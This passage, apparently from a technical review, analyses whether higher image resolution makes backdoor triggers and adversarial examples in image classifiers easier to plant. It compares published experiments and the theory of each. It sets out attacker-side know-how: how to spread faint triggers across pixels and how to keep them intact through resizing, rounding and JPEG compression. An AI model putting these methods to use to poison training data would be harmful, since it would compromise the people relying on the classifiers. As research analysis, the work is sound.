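The block size matters most for the resolution claim. The larger images have 49 times as many values, but their trigger pattern has only about four times as many random signs. If someone shrank a poisoned traffic-sign image to 32 by 32 pixels, each 14-pixel block would become 2 pixels wide, and most of the pattern would survive. The experiment therefore did not test the fine patterns that only a high-resolution image can hold.

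The number of poisoned images favours CIFAR-10. In the last section's one-step calculation, the learning signal depends on the number of poisoned images divided by the square root of the total, which is about 11 for CIFAR-10 and 3.4 for the signs. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports reproducing the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 with only about 75 poisoned images. That attack used a visible patch, and a faint trigger may need more images, but the 2,500 in CIFAR-10 are a generous supply.

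The make-up of the target class probably favours the signs. An average class in the sign collection has about 74 training images, so 228 poisoned ones would outnumber the genuine members three to one. On CIFAR-10 the genuine dogs outnumber the poisoned images two to one. A network has more reason to rely on the trigger when most images with a given label contain it. (Wang and colleagues chose the sign class at random and don't give its size, so the exact ratio is uncertain.)

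The images also differ in content. A traffic sign fills much of its picture with flat colour and a few sharp edges, while CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles against varied backgrounds. The signs have less texture, so there is less noise to obscure a faint pattern. Wang and colleagues describe the sign photographs as high-resolution images that people typically resize to 224 by 224. Because the photographs did not all start at that size, it is unclear how much real detail the larger size added.

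More classes probably make attacks harder, sometimes drastically. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) kept the number of poisoned images at 12,000 while moving to larger versions of ImageNet with more classes and more training images. A baseline attack succeeded 99.98% of the time with 2,000 classes and 0.03% with 4,000. The attacks in this paper target every class at once, so doubling the classes also halved the number of poisoned images per class. Even so, the size of the drop suggests that comparing success rates across datasets can be very misleading.

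The two colour datasets had the same poisoning rate but differed in every other factor that decides a backdoor's success in the statistical theory of Wang, Kundu and colleagues.

### Other comparisons of small and large images

There seems to be no published replication of the 2022 trigger, and no backdoor study that varies only resolution. The closest comparisons are mostly evidence against the resolution claim, although they have similar weaknesses.

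Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested four triggers on CIFAR-10 and on Flowers, a collection of 224 by 224 pixel photographs of five kinds of flower. One trigger blended faint, smooth stripes into the whole picture.

| Network | Stripes, CIFAR-10 | Stripes, Flowers | Black square, CIFAR-10 | Black square, Flowers |
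|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90% | 24% | 74% | 75% |
| NasNet | 63% | 18% | 74% | 65% |
| NasNet-Mobile | 79% | 14% | 67% | 33% |

(Attack success rates before any retraining on clean data.)

The stripes did much worse on Flowers than on CIFAR-10 with all three networks, while the black square did equally well on both with ResNet-50. If higher resolution helped dispersed patterns in particular, the stripes should have done better on Flowers. But the stripes are smooth, and networks seem to learn coarse, faint patterns less readily than fine ones. The attacks on Flowers also used fewer than 100 poisoned images each, compared with several hundred on CIFAR-10.

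The two collections may have had the same input size. The black square was 22 pixels wide and sat 22 pixels from the top and left edges, so it could not have fitted on a 32 by 32 picture. Truong and colleagues probably enlarged the CIFAR-10 images before adding the trigger. If so, the fall from 90% to 24% came entirely from the data and the number of poisoned images, and is a good measure of how much those factors can matter without a difference in input size.

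In tests at different opacities, more opaque stripes could be much more effective, and the best results came when a person could plainly see the pattern. This is closer to what we would expect from the theory than the flat curve in the 2022 paper is.

The chessboard experiments in the last section also go against the resolution claim, since networks learned the faint pattern on CIFAR-10 but not on three sets of larger images. Abad and colleagues enlarged the images in each of their three datasets to a different size, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of resolution from that of content either.

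### A test that would isolate resolution

Research on adversarial examples already has a suitable design for testing the effect of image size. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large pictures of seeds, food and computer-generated scenes to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels across. They used the same training and test split at every size and trained a separate network for each. The classes, subjects and number of pictures therefore stayed fixed while the input dimension changed.

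A backdoor version of the experiment would poison the same pictures at every size and compare at least two kinds of trigger. A coarse trigger would have a fixed number of blocks, which would grow with the picture. A fine trigger would give every pixel its own random sign. If only the fine trigger became easier to learn at higher resolution, the benefit would come from the extra detail a larger image can hold. If both became easier, the number of pixels would matter even for a pattern that a small image can carry. A patch covering a fixed share of the picture would show whether backdoors in general became easier to plant.

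The useful measurement is the smallest trigger amplitude that reaches a chosen success rate, because success rates near 100% hide differences in strength. The accounts in the previous sections predict different changes in this amplitude when images grow from 64 to 256 pixels across. The weighted-sum formula predicts a fourfold reduction, while a network that averages the responses of small filters would manage about a twofold reduction at best. For the coarse trigger, the amplitude could barely fall at all, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much the same noise and averaging more of them removes little of it.

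Some differences would remain. Shrinking a picture removes detail that the ordinary task may need, so the networks' clean accuracy would change along with resolution. A filter of fixed width also covers a smaller share of a larger picture. The networks would also have to accept each picture without resizing it. One of the four designs that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested, which uses the image encoder CLIP, first resizes every picture to 224 by 224. With such a network, a 400-pixel picture gives the attacker no more input values than a 64-pixel one.

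Repeating the runs would matter as much as the design. Flynn and colleagues averaged their ResNet-18 results over 25 runs, and Abad and colleagues repeated each experiment five times. The 2022 comparison appears to have only one run per amplitude, so a difference of two or three points between image sizes could easily be due to chance. A test with viewers at a fixed display size would then show whether the weaker trigger was also harder to see, which no similarity score can establish.

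## Does a larger input by itself make a network easier to fool?

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether adversarial examples become easier to make as images grow. Those who think they do argue that many small changes add up, as with dispersed triggers, except that the attacker fits the pattern to the network's existing weights.

### The linear argument

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy set out the best-known version in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Take a single weighted sum, w·x, where x is the list of pixel values and w the list of weights. An attacker who changes each value by m grey levels, up or down to match the sign of its weight, makes all the changes add up, as they do for a dispersed trigger. If the weights have an average magnitude of a, and there are n values, the sum rises by

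m × a × n

The limit m does not depend on image size, but the rise grows in proportion to n, so moving from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels would make the rise 49 times as large. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography" because the model responds to a faint signal that happens to match its weights, even when the picture contains much stronger signals. They concluded that a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

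### The ordinary signal grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the attack's effect matters only relative to the ordinary value of w·x, which also grows with n. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image grows, the ratio of the attack's effect to w·x stays constant.

They tested this by training a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, once on the original 28 by 28 MNIST digits and once on digits enlarged to 200 by 200, with slight random noise added at both sizes. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the attack needed an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small digits and 31 on the large ones to get 99% of the test digits misclassified. By this reference's calculation, that is a typical (root-mean-square) change of about 42 grey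 levels per pixel at the small size and 40 at the large size, so having 51 times as many pixels to change barely helped the attacker.

Tanay and Griffin also built a classification problem with many dimensions and no adversarial examples. Every picture was 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned weights near zero for the noise and equal weights for the right half. An attacker has to turn the black half grey and then white to change the classifier's answer, and a person would see the change and agree with the new label.

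In their own explanation, real pictures fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. Training sets where the class boundary crosses this sheet but does little to set its angle. If the boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, it still separates the clean pictures, but a small step off the sheet crosses it. A stronger penalty on large weights reduces this tilt, which happens along directions in which the data vary little. Flynn and colleagues found planted triggers most effective in these same directions.

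The linear argument and the objection apply to different parts of the weights. One part responds to real differences between the classes. As the image grows, this part raises the scores of ordinary pictures as fast as it raises the attack's effect. The other part is left over from random initialisation or overfitting, and its contributions mostly cancel on ordinary pictures. An attacker can make these contributions add up by matching the signs of the weights. Whether a larger input helps the attacker therefore depends on how much of this leftover part remains after training.

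### Weights shrink as the input grows

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the linear argument in another way, by letting the average weight a depend on the number of inputs d. A unit that adds up d inputs with random weights of fixed size would produce larger outputs as d grew, so the standard method for setting initial weights makes them shrink as 1/√d. The attack's effect is then m × d × 1/√d, or m√d, which grows 7 times instead of 49 between 32 by 32 and 224 by 224 images.

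They proved that the same rule holds for deep networks at the start of training. The output's response to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. Wider layers create more paths but have smaller weights, and the two effects cancel, so the typical response per pixel is 1/√d whatever the network's depth or the width of its layers. The proof covers fully connected and convolutional networks with random, independent weights and units that set negative values to zero, but not networks with shortcuts between layers, such as ResNet.

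The same theorem shows that the L2 norm of the output's response to the pixels does not depend on d. A perturbation of fixed L2 norm can therefore shift the output by about the same amount at any image size. A larger input helps an attacker only if the limit on the perturbation applies to each pixel separately, as in the weighted-sum model of a planted trigger.

Trained networks no longer have random weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the rule experimentally. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 64, 128 and 256 pixels across by copying pixels, then trained networks with the same number of weights at each size. After ordinary training, the size of the response still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became easier to fool. The attacks changed each value by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, or about 0.2 of a grey level, so rounding to whole grey levels would have erased them.

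They then used adversarial training, which teaches the network to classify attacked training pictures correctly. As they made this training stronger, image size affected vulnerability less and less, and eventually not at all. Accuracy on clean pictures began to fall at about the same point. For a given accuracy, adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at every image size, as if they had first shrunk the pictures back to 32 by 32.

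Larger images helped the defender in one respect when they contained real detail. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues assembled about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes at 256 by 256 pixels and trained networks on these and on shrunken copies. Vulnerability again rose with image size, but adversarial training achieved a much better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the small ones.

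The network's design also affected how easy it was to fool. Average pooling combines k values using fixed weights of 1/k, which are smaller than the usual random weights of about 1/√k. In theory, if a network reduces the image to a single point using only average pooling, its vulnerability at the start of training should not depend on image size. In tests on CIFAR-10, with 20 networks of each type, average pooling made networks harder to fool than the alternatives did, but by less than the theory predicts.

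Training also seems to control the network's behaviour mainly near the training pictures. During training, the network's response to small changes shrank on those pictures but grew on test pictures, and the gap between the two widened in proportion to √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training data, networks return towards the properties they had at initialisation.

### A bound from high-dimensional geometry

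Another line of argument concerns the space of images instead of the network. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, treat a picture with n values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. Suppose that a classifier assigns at most half the cube's volume to some class. The rest of the cube then counts as "wrong answer" for that class. A fact known as concentration of measure implies that nearly every point in the cube lies close to any region that fills at least half of it. The share of the class's pictures that are either misclassified already or have an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε is at least

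1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, compared with an even spread. (The published theorem has a factor of 2 too many in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct from the proof.)

If the class were pure noise, with every possible picture equally likely, U would be 1, and the formula would give 99.3% at a distance of 1. The formula does not include image size, so this distance stays the same as the image grows. An L2 norm of 1, spread evenly, changes each value by 4.6 grey levels on a 32 by 32 colour image and by 0.66 on a 224 by 224 one.

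In real images, unlike pure noise, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so each class occupies a tiny part of the cube and U becomes enormous. To measure this, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed each class in a box aligned with its main directions of variation and wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn). For pictures of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the volume shrinks faster than exponentially as the image grows.

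The bound is informative only if π times the MSE exceeds λ. By this reference's calculation, that requires a typical change of about 129 grey levels at 32 by 32, and about 245, nearly the whole range from black to white, at 96 by 96. The estimates of λ are rough, because each class needed at least 30,000 pictures and most of these were flipped, rotated, cropped or filtered copies. But actual attacks have an MSE of around 10⁻⁴ or less, so λ would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the bound to be informative.

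### What happens if every pixel becomes a block?

Shafahi and colleagues isolated the effect of image size by replacing each MNIST pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of pixels by b² and every L2 distance between images by b. They proved that if an attacker can fool every classifier of the original digits with a change of L2 norm ε, fooling every classifier of the enlarged digits takes a change of norm bε. The change per pixel is the same, so enlarging the images doesn't help the attacker.

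The defender's best reply is a classifier that averages each block and passes the result to a network for small images. If the attacker changes the pixels in a block by different amounts, some of the change cancels in the average. The most efficient attack therefore changes all b² copies of a pixel equally, which requires exactly b times the original L2 norm.

In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, normally trained networks became far easier to fool as the digits were enlarged. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. The L2 norm of the change needed to fool them doubled when the digits were enlarged from 28 to 56 pixels across, and doubled again at 112. Shafahi and colleagues therefore attribute the weakness to training, since the enlarged digits themselves are no easier to attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 images enlarged by copying pixels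 also suggest this.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 pictures were much easier to fool than networks trained on 56 by 56 greyscale digits, with or without adversarial training. The inputs are nearly the same size (3,072 and 3,136 values), and both datasets have ten classes. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Directions that the pictures do not use

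Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, return to the idea of a thin sheet. They distinguish the input dimension from the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which pictures vary near any given picture. Three methods gave estimates of 9, 28 and 32 for the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10, whose images each have 3,072 pixel values. As in Manoj and Blum's subspace example, training does little to constrain the network's response in the other directions.

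Their clearest experiment puts a grey border, which carries no information, around MNIST digits. This increases the input dimension without changing the distance between any two pictures. On clean digits, a weight attached to a border pixel adds the same constant to every sum, so the network can offset it with its other constants and has no reason to shrink it. But an attacker can change the border pixels and exploit those weights. As the border grew wider, the L2 norm of the change needed to fool the network fell and then levelled off. A defender could crop the border, so this weakness too comes from the trained network rather than the task.

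In two-layer networks, the change per pixel needed to leave the sheet and cross the boundary provably tends to zero as the number of unused dimensions grows, while the L2 norm of the whole change levels off at a constant. The proof assumes well-separated clusters of data and training run to completion.

Haldar and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels across. The input dimension rose from 12,288 to 307,200, but one estimate of the intrinsic dimension stayed at 12 and another rose only from 21 to 23. The networks were about 99% accurate at every size, averaged over 30 runs. Attacks limited to the same change per pixel, up to 16 grey levels, were more effective at higher resolution.

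This test keeps the subject matter fixed, unlike a comparison of MNIST with ImageNet, but the same limit per pixel allows a change with an L2 norm five times as large at 320 pixels per side as at 64. So the networks could have failed more often under this limit at the higher resolution even if fooling them took a larger total change.

### 192 networks at four image sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a much broader study, using three image collections: VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes; Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food; and ResynthDB, with 17,411 computer-generated pictures that the network had to sort by which of ten image generators made them.

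They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four designs, four versions of each design, three picture collections and four picture sizes from 64 to 400 pixels across. The designs were MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier attached to CLIP. One version of each had no defence, one had adversarial training, and the other two cleaned the pictures first, one by JPEG compression and the other with a denoising network.

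The attack had access to each network's weights and altered a picture in small steps until the label changed. This gives an estimate of the smallest MSE that would fool the network on that picture. The main result for each network is the MSE that was enough to fool it on 90% of the test pictures it had originally classified correctly.

For the most robust network at each size, this MSE fell about 15-fold between 64 and 400 pixels for the seeds, 6-fold for the food and 23-fold for the generated pictures. The trend was the same at other success rates. Adversarial training produced the most robust network in 11 of the 12 combinations of collection and size, so even networks trained to resist attacks could be fooled by smaller changes per pixel on larger pictures.

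Forcing the network to give one chosen label was harder than causing any error, but not by much. For the most robust networks, it took 2.2 to 3.9 times the MSE on average, or about 1.5 to 2 times the change per pixel. The MSE ratio fell steadily from 3.6 to 2.6 as the food pictures got larger. For the generated pictures, it fell at first but was back at 3.9 by 400 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that the extra change needed to force a chosen label should vanish in high dimensions, but the proof uses the same geometric bound that their measurements of real classes undermine.

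### Change per pixel or total change?

The MSE can fall as images grow even if the L2 norm does not. The table uses this reference's own calculations to convert the published MSE values for the most robust networks into a typical change per value and an L2 norm.

| Pictures | Measure | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | MSE, in millionths | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
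| Seeds | Typical change, in grey levels | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Seeds | L2 norm | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food | MSE, in millionths | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 |
| Food | Typical change, in grey levels | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Food | L2 norm | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Generated | MSE, in millionths | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Generated | Typical change, in grey levels | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
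| Generated | L2 norm | 0.93 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

(The MSE and L2 norm are on the 0 to 1 scale. The paper also gives 3.28 for the last MSE value, which would make the fall 22-fold.)

As images got larger, the change per pixel needed to fool the network fell in every dataset, but the L2 norm of the change was higher at 400 pixels than at 64. Larger images would therefore be easier to attack under a fixed limit on the change per pixel, but harder under a fixed limit on the L2 norm.

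These figures lie between the two theoretical cases. The change per pixel fell by a factor of 3.9 for the seeds, 2.4 for the food and 4.8 for the generated pictures. If the L2 norm had stayed constant, as in the √d theorem, it would have fallen by a factor of 6.25, the ratio of the widths. If the extra pixels had brought no gain, as in the theorem on copied blocks, it would not have fallen.

Of the three results, the food result best isolates the effect of image size, because ResNet-50 with adversarial training was the most robust network at every size. For the seeds, the most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 from 128 pixels up, and most of the fall in MSE came with that change of network. From 128 to 400 pixels, the MSE for the seeds fell only 2.3-fold, similar to the 2.6-fold fall for the food.

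The settings for adversarial training may also have favoured small pictures. They allowed 200 steps of size 0.01 at every image size. If each step had an L2 norm of 0.01, as is usual in attacks of this type, the total change in training could not exceed an L2 norm of 2. Spread evenly, a change of that size is 4.6 grey levels per value at 64 pixels but only 0.7 at 400. The networks for large pictures would then have been trained against much fainter changes, and part of the apparent effect of size would come from the training.

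This problem does not affect networks without a defence, and their results are mixed. For the food pictures, the L2 norm needed to fool them rose with image size in all four designs. For the generated pictures, it rose in two designs but fell in ResNet-50 (from 0.29 to 0.16) and MobileNet (from 0.30 to 0.20). Those two networks became easier to fool on larger pictures by either measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that size matters more when a task depends on weak cues, and recognising which program made a picture is probably such a task.

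The overall trend could come from geometry, from the pictures or from the design of neural networks. Experiments that enlarged images by copying pixels or adding grey borders point to network design, because the extra values add nothing to the task. Shrinking real photographs cannot settle the question, since it removes fine detail that both the classifier and the attacker could use.

### Changes too small to store

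Some of the smallest results are below the error from rounding to whole grey levels, which is an MSE of about 1.3 millionths. At 400 pixels, this was true of seven of the eight undefended networks for food and generated pictures. The undefended ResNet-50 on generated pictures had an MSE of 0.053 millionths, a typical change of 0.06 of a grey level, and rounding would remove nearly all of that change.

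The study does not mention rounding the attacked pictures. An attacker could allow for rounding by changing only a few values, each by one whole level. Changing one value in nine by a full level gives the same L2 norm as changing all of them by a third of a level. This may still fool the network if the changed values are the ones it is most sensitive to, but the published figures do not show how much extra change would be needed. Rounding matters less for the most robust seed and food networks, because the typical changes to their pictures are well above one grey level.

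### What size does CLIP see?

CLIP resizes every picture to 224 by 224, which complicates the comparison. The paper does not state whether the attacks came before or after this step. It describes the resizing as part of preparing the data for CLIP, which suggests the attacks came afterwards. But it also defines the attacked pictures as having values between 0 and 1, and CLIP's preparation rescales values out of that range.

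If the attacks came before resizing, the number of values the attacker controlled changed with picture size, although the network always received the same number. If they came after resizing, every CLIP network had 150,528 input values, so input dimension cannot explain why the MSE needed to fool the undefended CLIP networks fell 10-fold for seeds, 6.5-fold for food and 26-fold for generated pictures. The detail in the pictures would have to be responsible. The fall for food pictures is close to the 7.8-fold fall for the undefended ResNet-50, whose input did grow.

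CLIP also affects one of the main results, because CLIP with JPEG compression was the most robust network on generated pictures at 400 pixels. Without CLIP, the most robust network at that size would be an EfficientNet with adversarial training. MSE would then fall about 48-fold instead of 23-fold, and the L2 norm would fall from 0.93 to 0.85 instead of rising.

### Attackers who cannot see the weights

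All these experiments assume an attacker who knows the network's weights and can compute at once which way to change every pixel. A black-box attacker has to send pictures to the network and observe its outputs, or attack a substitute network and hope that the same changes also fool the target. A larger input makes the first method harder, because testing each pixel value separately would take 49 times as many queries for a 224 by 224 picture as for a 32 by 32 one.

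Practical attacks avoid testing every value. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 attacks that query the network and 30 that rely on a substitute network, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Among attacks that can see the network's confidence scores, the best used a substitute network to help choose the direction of their changes to the image, which greatly reduced the number of queries. The benchmark cannot isolate the effect of image size, because the two datasets differ in classes and content, and Zheng and colleagues attacked a different set of networks on each.

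## What does an attacker gain and lose in moving from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224?

An attacker who plants a trigger chooses the pattern before training, so a larger image does not require extra queries, although it can for adversarial examples. Moving to 224 by 224 gives the attacker 49 times as many values to change. How much of this extra room the attacker can use depends on the image file, which stores only whole-number pixel values, and on the software that resizes, crops or compresses the image before the network receives it.

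### More room for the pattern

A trigger of ±4 over a 32 by 32 picture has an L2 norm of about 222 grey levels. On a 224 by 224 picture, a pattern with the same norm needs only a seventh of the amplitude, or 0.57. The attacker could also keep the norm the same by changing a third of the values by 1, a twelfth by 2 or one in 49 by 4. The last option is equivalent to placing the small trigger, at full strength, in a 32 by 32 corner of the large picture. If pixels are independent, a weighted sum matched to the pattern detects all of these equally well, so the attacker can choose between changing many values slightly and changing fewer values by more.

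People notice a faint pattern most easily in the plainest part of a picture, such as the sky, so it helps an attacker to leave that part untouched. Leaving three-quarters of a picture untouched doubles the amplitude needed in the rest, from 4 grey levels to 8 at 32 by 32 but only from 0.57 to 1.14 at 224 by 224. Wang and colleagues left the margins unchanged at both sizes for a different reason. Some defenders map which parts of a picture influence the network, and they would find nothing in an untouched margin.

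A 224 by 224 picture can also hold finer patterns, with up to 112 cycles across its width instead of 16. People may miss such patterns at ordinary display sizes, and Rao and colleagues found that networks learned fine noise more easily than coarse noise. But image processing removes fine detail first.

### Triggers that differ from picture to picture

A trigger computed for each picture can adapt to it, whereas a fixed trigger covers the same places wherever the sky is. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, tested this idea on 224 by 224 pictures using steganography, the practice of hiding a message in an innocent-looking picture. One neural network, the encoder, adds noise that carries a short text. A second network learns to read the text back, which forces the noise to carry it. The encoder's training also penalises visible differences.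 The noise depends on the picture as well as the text, so it differs from picture to picture.

The experiments used photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and the faces of 100 people, with 10% of the training pictures poisoned. The table compares the results with those of two triggers that use a 20 by 20 pixel white square.

| Trigger | Success, ImageNet | Success, faces | Largest change, ImageNet | Typical change, ImageNet |
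|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 99.7% | 100% | 236 | 13 |
| White square at 10% opacity | 95.8% | 99.1% | 23 | 1.3 |
| Noise that differs by picture | 99.5% | 100% | 83 | 11 |

(Changes are in grey levels. The typical change is the root mean square over the whole picture, converted from the published signal-to-noise ratios.)

With the picture-specific noise, clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and poisoning only 2% of the training pictures still gave a success rate above 95%. But the noise typically changes values by 11 grey levels, which gives it about four times the L2 norm of the ±3 trigger that Wang and colleagues used on traffic signs. Li and colleagues judge that their pictures still look natural, while the faint square is obvious on a dark background even though its figures are much better.

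They also tested how closely the noise was tied to its picture by adding noise made for one picture to another. The success rate dropped from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet but stayed at 98.1% on faces, perhaps because faces are so alike that their noise is too. The backdoor also worked on kinds of picture not used in training. When the encoder added noise to pictures of random pixels, the attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time.

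These experiments don't show that such a trigger needs a large picture, because every picture was the same size. Warping and reduced colour depth also change each picture differently, and both have worked at 32 by 32. Resolution should matter more if the trigger has to carry a message. By extrapolation from the watermarking estimates of Langelaar and colleagues, a typical change of 11 grey levels could carry roughly 24 bits in a 32 by 32 picture, enough for three letters, and more than 1,000 bits in a 224 by 224 one. But the classifier only has to recognise that the encoder has altered the picture, not read the message.

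### The smallest step

Common image files store grey levels as whole numbers, so they cannot store a change of 0.57. Once the amplitude is down to 1, an attacker can weaken the trigger further only by changing fewer values. The table shows how many values a ±1 pattern can change in the large picture while matching the L2 norm of a trigger in the small one.

| Amplitude over the whole 32 × 32 picture | Same L2 norm spread over 224 × 224 | Share of 224 × 224 values changed by ±1 |
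|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2% |

In the weighted-sum model, the attacker loses nothing by this, because the L2 norm stays the same. The attacker may lose something against a network built from small filters. If the changed pixels are scattered at random, a 3 by 3 filter usually covers only about three of them at a time, so it responds more weakly to the pattern than if they were next to each other.

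Pixel values can only change in whole steps, but this has not been the main obstacle so far. On the traffic-sign images, Wang and colleagues' trigger was already less reliable at an amplitude of 2, twice the smallest possible change.

Wang and colleagues describe an older method from *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), in which the attacker writes a trigger, such as a string of text, into the last binary digit of the pixel values. No value changes by more than one grey level, the smallest possible step, and about half don't change at all because their last digit is already right. The 2019 paper reports that triggers from this method and a second one were fairly effective on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs, all collections of small images.

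Wang and colleagues point out that a defender can erase this trigger by setting the last digits at random. This does not erase a pattern that adds or subtracts 1. Adding 1 to an even value changes only the last digit, which the defender then overwrites. But adding 1 to an odd value, such as 3, carries over into the higher digits and leaves a shift of two levels after randomising. Averaged over many pixels, the pattern keeps its full strength of one level, with a little extra noise.

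### What resizing removes

Many systems accept photographs of any size and shrink them to fit the network. Suppose the network takes 32 by 32 pixels and the system averages each 7 by 7 block of a 224 by 224 picture. If the trigger randomly adds or subtracts 3 grey levels at each pixel, each block contains nearly as many subtractions as additions. Averaging cancels most of the pattern and reduces its amplitude to about 3/√49, or 0.43 grey levels. A pattern that uses the same sign throughout each block does not cancel, as long as its blocks line up with the ones being averaged.

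| Pattern of ±3 on a 224 × 224 picture | Typical amplitude at 32 × 32, blocks lined up | Typical amplitude at 32 × 32, worst alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Random sign for every pixel | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Random signs in 2-pixel blocks | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random signs in 7-pixel blocks | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Random signs in 14-pixel blocks | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The picture itself keeps most of its contrast after averaging, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar. If the block averages vary as widely as single pixels did, d′ for the random pixel-by-pixel pattern falls from about 16 to 0.3. The chessboard, which networks learned easily on CIFAR-10, almost disappears. The 14-pixel blocks that Wang and colleagues used on the traffic signs would keep at least three-quarters of their amplitude, but nearly the same pattern would have fitted in a 32 by 32 picture.

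A trigger that depends on the extra resolution therefore cannot survive heavy shrinking, so the attacker has to choose between using the fine detail and making a trigger that works without it.

The number of pixels in the file is therefore a poor measure of the attacker's opportunities. A 12-megapixel photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has about 240 times as many pixels as a 224 by 224 input. If a system shrinks it by averaging until the shorter side is 224 pixels, a random pixel-by-pixel pattern of ±3 falls to about 0.22. An attacker who knows the network's input size can submit a picture that already has that size, and the pattern arrives intact. Enlarging a picture later does not restore lost detail, so the smallest size it passes through on its way to the network limits how much detail can reach the network.

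### Cropping, rotation and compression

Removing part of the trigger by cropping does little damage. Cutting a 224 by 224 picture to 200 by 200 keeps 80% of its area and reduces d′ by about 11%. Shifting the trigger does more damage. If a detector's weights copy a random pixel-by-pixel pattern exactly, a shift of one pixel leaves no match on average. A pattern of 14-pixel blocks shifted sideways by one pixel still matches over 13/14 of its area, and a pattern of 4-pixel blocks matches over three-quarters.

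Rotation affects fine patterns more on large pictures. Turning a picture by 5 degrees moves a pixel at the middle of one edge by about 1.4 pixels at 32 by 32 and 9.8 pixels at 224 by 224. At either size, only pixels within about six pixels of the centre move by less than half a pixel, and that area covers 10% of the small picture and 0.2% of the large one.

Wang and colleagues measured what happens to their trigger when a defender alters the pictures in these ways.

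| Alteration | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Belgian signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Random crop | 94.0% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Rotation by up to 5 degrees | 89.2% | 96.0% | 98.7% |
| Left–right flip | 89.4% | 95.6% | 98.6% |

(Attack success rates.)

There was almost no loss on the two colour datasets, but the training set included randomly cropped and rotated copies of the poisoned pictures, so the networks had learned to recognise the trigger in many positions. The wide blocks and the mirrored pattern also helped. These figures show that a hired trainer can prepare a network for such alterations, but they provide little evidence about a fine pattern that a data supplier, who does not control the training, adds in one fixed position.

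JPEG compression damages fine patterns in another way. It divides a picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each square as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. The steps are larger for finer waves because people see fine detail poorly. In the example table published with the JPEG standard, one step in a square's average brightness is 2 grey levels, while one step in the finest wave corresponds to a typical change of about 12 grey levels.

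If a trigger changes brightness by ±3 and a JPEG square lies inside one large block of its pattern, the square's average shifts by 3 grey levels. That is one and a half steps, so rounding leaves a shift of 2 or 4. A ±3 chessboard mainly changes the finest wave, by about 2.5 grey levels. This is less than half a step, so rounding removes it in smooth areas. At the "quality 90" setting of common software, the steps are a fifth as large and the main part of the ±3 chessboard survives, but a ±1 chessboard still disappears from smooth areas. In textured areas the picture's own fine waves are strong, so even a faint trigger can push some of them to the next step and leave a trace.

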